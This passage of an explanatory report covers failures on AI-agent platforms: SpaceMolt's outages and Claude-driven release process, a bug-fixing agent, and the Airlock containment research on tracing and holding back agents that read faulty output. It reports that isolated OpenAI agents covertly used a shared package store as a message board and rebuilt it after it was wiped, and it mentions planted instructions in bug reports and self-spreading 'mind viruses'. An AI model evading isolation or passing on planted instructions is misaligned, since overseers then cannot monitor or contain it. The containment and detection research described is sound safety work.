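For example, if 1,000 agents each call once an hour, and each call creates two-hour missions for ten players, the number of active missions would level off at 20,000. Without expiry or another form of clean-up, just one of these agents could add 87,600 missions in a year. SpaceMolt doesn't give the actual expiry time.

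### Three human approvals

SpaceMolt's three-person team released 798 versions of the server in its first 86 days, an average of one every 2.6 hours. Claude wrote almost all of the roughly 220,000 lines of code, and most of the team doesn't know Go. According to SpaceMolt's *How Code Gets Written*, one developer explains what he wants the game to do and leaves Claude to find the relevant code.

Before a change reaches players, it goes through several checks:

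- Software on the developer's computer looks for formatting problems and common programming errors.
- A release command runs the full set of tests, while two copies of Claude review the change. One looks for risks such as lost data and conflicts between simultaneous tasks. The other checks that new or altered player commands work in all nine parts of the system that handle them. A developer then approves the change.
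- Automatic tests run again, including some that use a real database. A developer approves the change a second time.
- Another program combines the approved changes into a batch. A developer reads the list of changes and approves their release.

These three human approvals provide less protection than three independent reviews would, because the developers, by their own account, usually approve a change if the tests pass and the AI reviewers are satisfied. If three people each independently missed 30% of faults, fewer than 3% would get past all of them, but if they all rely on the same summaries, close to 30% could.

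The AI reviewers missed the database problem because nothing in the line of code itself looked dangerous. To recognise the problem, a reviewer had to know that the code ran every minute for every player and wrote to the database each time. The tests with a real database missed it too, because they didn't simulate 1,200 agents playing at once.

The distress system's failure was simpler. The system did what the developers had asked for, so a test that sent one call and checked for the missions would have passed. To catch the problem, the developers needed a test that sent thousands of calls and measured how much data remained afterwards.

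The game's creator, Ian Langworth, had expected AI-written software to make an online game's technical demands more manageable. A small team built the game quickly with Claude, but then had to maintain more code than it could read.

### Every version reaches everyone

SpaceMolt's published accounts don't describe any release to only some of the players. The old and new servers overlap for a few seconds when a version changes, but all connections close and every agent reconnects to the new version. The server now warns connected players about 60 seconds beforehand.

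Releasing each version to a tenth of the agents first probably wouldn't have prevented the April outages, since a small trial can easily miss faults that depend on load or unusual behaviour. It would also be difficult given how often SpaceMolt releases new versions. If each version had to run on a small group for 24 hours, the developers would typically have about nine versions in testing at once. They could group more changes into each release, but then it would be harder to find which change caused a fault.

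A load test would have been more likely to reproduce the bursts of database writes. The developers could also have tested individual commands by running each one at the maximum permitted rate for a day. For distress calls, that would mean 8,640 calls and, at 25 missions per call, 216,000 missions.

### Players as testers

cahaseler (2026), in *Behind the Scenes*, gives a developer's defence of testing new code on the players. With more than 700 agents online, faults in important systems appear within minutes, and the team can sometimes release a fix in under an hour. cahaseler wouldn't recommend this approach where the stakes are high, but considers it acceptable for a hobby project.

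cahaseler also runs two of the game's players. One is an industrial faction with several accounts, and the other is a lone pilot who fights and explores. Together they use most of the game's main systems, so they often encounter faults before anyone else reports them. But their activity resembles ordinary play, and neither would necessarily send 2,300 distress calls.

According to cahaseler, a fault usually affects only a small part of the game because the game consists of hundreds of separate commands. For example, a broken crafting recipe doesn't prevent anyone from fighting. The April outages were exceptions because the faults affected market records, playing time and distress calls, which don't sound essential but all relied on the same server process or database as the rest of the game.

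An earlier failure, which cahaseler described in March, was harder to diagnose. The server froze exactly 17 minutes after every restart. cahaseler was about to leave on a 12-hour journey and spent the next 24 hours trying to fix the problem, largely from a phone. Each fix seemed to work until the 17 minutes were up, so each one took that long to test.

Agents' accounts of problems can also be unreliable. During the repeated freezes, some treated the outages as part of the story. Others wrote about being trapped in hyperspace when a connection timed out during a jump. cahaseler adds that agents often invent bugs or misunderstand how the game works. A human therefore reviews every reply from the AI that represents the developers on the game's forum, because other agents could act on a confident but wrong answer.

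Agents are nevertheless good at finding faults by trying unusual actions. They had already had four days to do so when the developers audited the game's security and fixed 28 critical problems in version 0.41.0, according to SpaceMolt. These included weaknesses in login checks, rate limits and the handling of simultaneous tasks. Some fixes dealt with transactions, in which several changes must all happen or all fail; otherwise, a player could lose money without receiving the goods.

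Other faults may not produce an obvious failure, and fast repairs don't help much until someone notices them. A program that reformatted the galaxy's files removed a piece of information from 1,908 locations, and nobody noticed until a player asked why the map was incomplete.

### An agent that repairs the game

On 17 April, the SpaceMolt team introduced an agent that handles bug reports from players on the chat service Discord. By 27 April, it had processed 51 discussions and released fixes for 33 of them. The agent helped with small problems that the team would not otherwise have had time to fix.

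The agent also caused problems in its first two weeks. SpaceMolt's *Dispatches from the Void* acknowledges, in its summary of *Two Weeks of Bugbot*, that things broke and the developers had to apologise. In a later version of the process, the agent consults the team, runs its own checks and returns the finished code to a human for release.

That last approval matters because a stranger's report could lead the agent to fix something that isn't broken, or could contain planted instructions. But the approval protects the game only if the person examines the change itself, because someone who reads only the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake. By the time SpaceMolt described this process, the server had grown to about 480,000 lines of code, and nobody on the team had read any of it.

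### Two hundred agents with one operator

SpaceMolt's *Operator Spotlight* (2026) profiles Brocktree, who runs about 200 agents. Roughly 160 mine, and another 40 carry their goods across the galaxy. One agent has stayed docked since the game's second day, receiving cargo and distributing it to the others. Brocktree makes the plans and relies heavily on scripts to carry them out, because scripts cost less than using a language model for every decision.

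At one point, the team noticed that this operator was using roughly half of the server's monthly bandwidth, the amount of data it sends and receives. If about 1,200 agents were online, as in April, Brocktree's would have made up a sixth of them, and each would have used about five times as much bandwidth as the average agent run by anyone else.

The limit of one change per time step didn't prevent this because it doesn't limit reading. If 200 agents at the same asteroid belt each request a list of nearby players once per ten-second step, each reply contains 199 names, so the server sends 39,800 names per step. With 400 agents, it would send 159,600, about four times as many.

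SpaceMolt has since limited these lists to 50 players. The same 200 agents would now receive a total of 10,000 names per step, and 400 would receive 20,000. Traffic still grows under the cap, but only in proportion to the number of agents.

Limiting logins per IP address helps mainly with sudden bursts of connections. At 30 logins a minute, Brocktree could connect 200 agents from one address in about seven minutes, and they could then stay online for days. An operator could also connect them faster by using several addresses.

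A limit for each operator would address the problem more directly. Screeps, for example, gives each account one computing budget, however many units it controls. SpaceMolt could give all agents linked to one website account a shared query allowance. Operators could get around such a limit by opening more accounts, as on Moltbook.

Such a limit might also be unpopular. Brocktree is one of the game's highest-tier paying supporters, whose contributions cover the game's hosting bill of about $330 a month. SpaceMolt doesn't report imposing a cap on Brocktree, who had instead parked the agents by July and is rebuilding the system to make far fewer queries.

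Other operators also account for a large share of the activity. In SpaceMolt's second month, an operator with more than 100 accounts stopped playing, and the number of events in the game fell by 56% overnight, even though those accounts probably made up only about a tenth of the agents online. A single bug in the software they shared could have affected more than half of the game's activity.

Another group of automated accounts repeatedly destroyed their own ships and returned to life, causing 634 deaths in one day. The behavior started and stopped suddenly, and the developers never found out whether it was a test, an attempt to exploit the game or a malfunction.

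### Faults and limits since April

The outages didn't lead SpaceMolt to release fewer versions. According to its *Patch Notes*, the game had 611 releases between 27 April and 26 July, when it reached its 1,407th. That is almost seven a day, compared with about three a day in the five weeks before 27 April.

SpaceMolt reports that on 12 May its developers fixed a fault that could leave the server stuck while starting after a new release. In June, some ships reappeared for sale every time someone bought them, which filled the market with unwanted listings until the developers fixed the problem on 28 June. Unlike Second Life's replicators, these listings multiplied only when someone bought a ship.

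In July, one unfinished pirate raid stopped all new raids across the galaxy. If a group of computer-controlled pirates returned home without one of its ships, the server counted the raid as still in progress and did not start another. The developers changed the rules so that a raid could end even if a ship never returned, and they made the server bring abandoned pirates home.

The developers have also tried to reduce traffic. Since 22 June, according to SpaceMolt, agents have been able to request notifications when nearby players arrive or leave. Previously, an agent might request the whole list of nearby players at every time step, even if nothing had changed. In July, SpaceMolt let agents turn off unwanted notifications while still receiving essential messages such as trade offers. The server also limits each IP address to 100 new persistent connections per minute.

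Error messages can also help prevent extra load. Since February, SpaceMolt's rate-limit errors have included the number of seconds an agent should wait before retrying. Without this information, a simple program might retry immediately and keep sending requests that the server has to reject.

On 23 July, the developers fixed a bug that sometimes failed to record money players had earned. It affected players who had done certain kinds of work, such as crafting. The developers restored the missing money, but it disappeared again, so they restored it permanently in a second update. They repaired the affected accounts individually rather than rolling back the game, so other players kept their recent progress.

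## Airlock: cutting off only the affected agents

A platform that shuts down completely, as Moltbook did, also stops agents that have done nothing wrong. *Airlock* describes software that holds back only the agents a fault may have reached. The researchers tested it on small groups of cooperating agents, including one that ran the lamps and announcements for a few meeting rooms. None of the tests took place in an online world.

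### Recording who read what

Suppose a planning agent writes a faulty schedule at noon. An assistant reads it at 12:01, and an agent that controls lamps reads the assistant's notes at 12:02. If someone notices the error at 12:03, stopping the planner is no longer enough, because two other agents already rely on its schedule.

Airlock can find those two because agents under its control have no direct connection to each other or to the lamps. A program on each agent's host machine relays and logs every message, file and command. A coordinator combines the logs into a graph that links each output to the agents that received it. Airlock counts all of an agent's inputs as used unless the agent declares which ones it used.

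Containment begins with an alert. Airlock raises one itself when an agent exceeds its permissions or resource limits. A wrong schedule breaks neither rule, so a separate detector has to raise that alert. The coordinator then follows the graph forward from the faulty output and marks everything that depends on it as tainted. An agent that read an earlier, correct version is not contained.

Airlock has two ways of holding back tainted agents. The default, full quarantine, pauses them, blocks their outgoing messages and commands, and holds anything they have already queued.

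The alternative, the optimized cut, tries to keep more of the group running. The operator lists protected effects, such as lamp commands, that tainted agents must not cause. The coordinator then looks for the least disruptive set of holds that prevents tainted agents from causing those effects. For example, it might withdraw the assistant's permission to control lamps but let it keep answering questions.

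A hold is useful only if it arrives in time. If t is the current time and d is the earliest time the effect could happen, the coordinator counts on a hold only if

**t + 50 ms + 400 ms < d.**

Airlock allows 50 milliseconds for planning and, by default, 400 milliseconds for the host to apply the hold. A hold on a lamp command due in 300 milliseconds therefore doesn't count.

Agents keep working while the coordinator decides, so the optimized cut may start with more holds than it needs. Each host confirms its holds, and the coordinator waits until it has read that host's log up to the confirmation. It then recalculates the cut and releases the unnecessary holds, but any permissions it has revoked stay revoked. In the main tests, confirmation took a median of 0.18 seconds.

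Airlock doesn't repair agents' memories, so an agent may still believe the wrong schedule after its release. It also doesn't detect repairs. In a trial with three coding agents, the incident stayed open while an agent read a tainted document to correct it. The researchers suggest adding a step in which someone declares the repaired document safe.

### A wrong booking in the calendar

In the meeting-room test, language-model agents read a shared calendar, set the lamps in three rooms and posted announcements. An assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule, and a simple program controlled the lobby lamps without reading the calendar. The researchers scored 161 runs across six setups. Five setups each used one model (Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT 6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5), and the sixth combined Claude and Qwen.

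In most runs, the researchers corrupted one booking as an agent read the calendar, and triggered the alert themselves 20 seconds later. The agent was either the planner, whose work affected every room, or the agent for a single room.

The agent that read the corrupted booking accepted it in all of these runs. Without containment, Gemma and the three commercial models took 75 wrong actions after the alert in 20 runs (52 lamp commands and 23 announcements). With either version of Airlock, no model took any. According to the lamps' own records, none of the 704 lamp commands that Airlock held reached a lamp.

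The optimized cut kept more of the service running than full quarantine did. When the planner had read the wrong booking, full quarantine stopped the assistant, so it answered none of the six questions. With the optimized cut, it answered five correctly, and the sixth was about the affected room. When only one room's agent had read the wrong booking, the other two rooms carried out all 20 of their scheduled lamp commands, while the affected room averaged 1.8 instead of its usual ten.

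### How much work each response keeps

The researchers call a run clean if no tainted agent causes a protected effect between the alert and the end of the run. Kept work is the share of healthy but at-risk work that still finishes, weighted by computing time and excluding anything that had to run twice.

Tests compared Airlock with the controls in A2A (Google's system for connecting agents) and LangGraph (a framework for building agents). They used groups of seven scripted agents, and one agent in each group produced a wrong result.

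| Response | Clean runs | Median kept work |
|---|---|---|
| A2A: block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| LangGraph: return to an earlier save | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock: optimized cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Blocking or cancelling only the source often failed because other agents had already read its output. Restoring an earlier save gave a clean state, but LangGraph then repeated 25 external actions.

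The medians exaggerate the difference between Airlock's two versions. In 48 matched runs, the optimized cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work than full quarantine, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 10.6, so there may be no real difference. The 46-point advantage the paper also reports comes from only ten pairs of runs, in which faulty agents spread errors at the highest rate tested. In 1,860 simulated pairs with spreading faults, the optimized cut kept slightly less work than full quarantine. Full quarantine also needed fewer than half as many control messages, so it seems a sensible default.

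Keeping an agent running isn't always useful. In another test, an assistant had stored a wrong schedule in its memory before the alert. The optimized cut blocked its lamp commands but let it keep talking, and it gave an average of 32.6 answers per run based on bad data and no correct ones. Under full quarantine, it gave no answers. The runs with the optimized cut still counted as clean because the researchers had not listed answers as protected effects.

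### Harm before the alert, and faults nobody notices

By the time of the alert in that test, the assistant had typically sent seven wrong lamp commands, with 13 still to come. Even perfect containment could therefore prevent only 65% of them. More generally,

**harm prevented = faults noticed × harm still to come at the alert × share of that harm stopped,**

with each term expressed as a fraction.

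The first term may be small. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs. Something flagged a problem in only 31% of them, and no response removed the faulty information. Multiplying 31% by 65% gives about 20% of harm prevented, even if containment never fails after an alert. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different systems. The 31% also covers only failed runs, and a language model did the classification.

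Better detection might therefore help more than cutting off agents more precisely. In 72% of the failed runs, agents had produced or received evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

Most of Airlock's tests avoid this problem because the researchers tell the coordinator exactly which output is wrong. In 36 other runs, the alert described only a later symptom, and 27 of those runs were clean. All nine failures came from a workflow where a fault in the original plan had also spread to branches that the coordinator didn't connect to the symptom.

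*From Spark to Fire* tests a defence that splits each message into separate claims, checks them without waiting for an alert, and blocks or rolls back the ones it rejects. In its fastest mode, 88% of runs produced a usable result without the planted error. The paper also tests two existing defences, one that monitored whole messages and one that restricted how agents passed on work. These kept the error out of 79% and 76% of runs, but only 11% and 16% of runs produced a usable result without the error.

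Detection did little without enforcement. When the researchers removed blocking and rollback but kept the checks, only 3.1% of runs avoided the error, compared with 2.2% without any defence. The checks also relied on a knowledge base the researchers had built. A market has no such list of correct prices, because prices change with every trade.

### Thousands of agents owned by strangers

Airlock failed when its researchers increased the group to 63 agents, far fewer than the roughly 1,200 online in SpaceMolt when its outages began. The coordinator fell about 30 to 90 seconds behind the logs and didn't confirm containment in any of 22 runs. Only one run was clean. The coordinator didn't release any holds too early, but it couldn't stop actions that happened before it had read the relevant logs. The researchers propose dividing the logs among several coordinators but haven't tested this.

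A public platform also can't record everything its agents read. It can log which agents requested a page, but not what they learned on another website. Airlock assumes that nobody tampers with its logs. Operators would have little reason to install software that lets a stranger freeze their agents.

Even agents with a single owner can communicate in unexpected places. *Airlock* cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, used a shared store of software packages as a message board. OpenAI stopped the tests and wiped the store, but newly started agents built another board within two days.

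Markets create a different problem because they can spread the effects of an error to agents that never saw it. Suppose an agent reads a false grain price and sells its stock cheaply. The market price falls, and a second agent sells too. The platform will miss the second agent unless it treats the market price as tainted, but then it has to hold back everyone who trades grain.

Airlock tracks whether agents were exposed to tainted text, whether or not it influenced them. In the trial with coding agents, it marked 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as tainted because of three outdated pieces of text. If 20 new agents read each tainted post on a public forum and each then wrote a post of its own, a single initial post would expose 20³ = 8,000 agents in the third round alone. Full quarantine would then be close to shutting down the site.

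Most of those agents might be unaffected. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) gave one of six copies of Grok 4.3 a false claim, and about a third of the agents that heard the claim adopted it. At that rate, only about 296 of the 8,000 would adopt the error. Agents in the meeting-room test may have accepted the booking every time because they read it in the calendar instead of hearing it from another agent.

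A platform could also slow the spread of errors by permanently limiting who can talk to whom. In the same experiment, the first agent passed the claim to an average of 0.67 others when it had two contacts, and to 1.67 when it had five. But agents also use their contacts to check facts. Niu and colleagues calculate that an agent that is right 65% of the time needs 16 equally reliable, independent contacts to reach 90% accuracy by majority vote. Airlock restricts communication only after an alert, so until then agents keep the contacts they use to check facts.

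Platforms can also warn the agents. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that persuade agents to pass them on, and found that a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost completely immune. A platform like Moltbook could add such a warning to its instruction file. The warning would probably help less against a false price, which doesn't rely on persuasion.

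It is hard to work out afterwards which agents influenced which. On Moltbook, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* found that commenting on a post had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote later, while *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that comments often trigger rapid reactions from other agents. Both can be true, since an agent can reply without changing its later posts. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) traces influence through shared phrases of two to five words. That method could wrongly link agents that all took the phrase "my human" from Moltbook's instructions.

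A game server could still use part of Airlock's method. It records which agents requested the false grain price, so it could delay only their grain sales for ten minutes while still letting them fly and chat. But an attacker could then block rivals' sales by posting a false price where they would read it, much as replicators used Second Life's region limits to keep bystanders from building.
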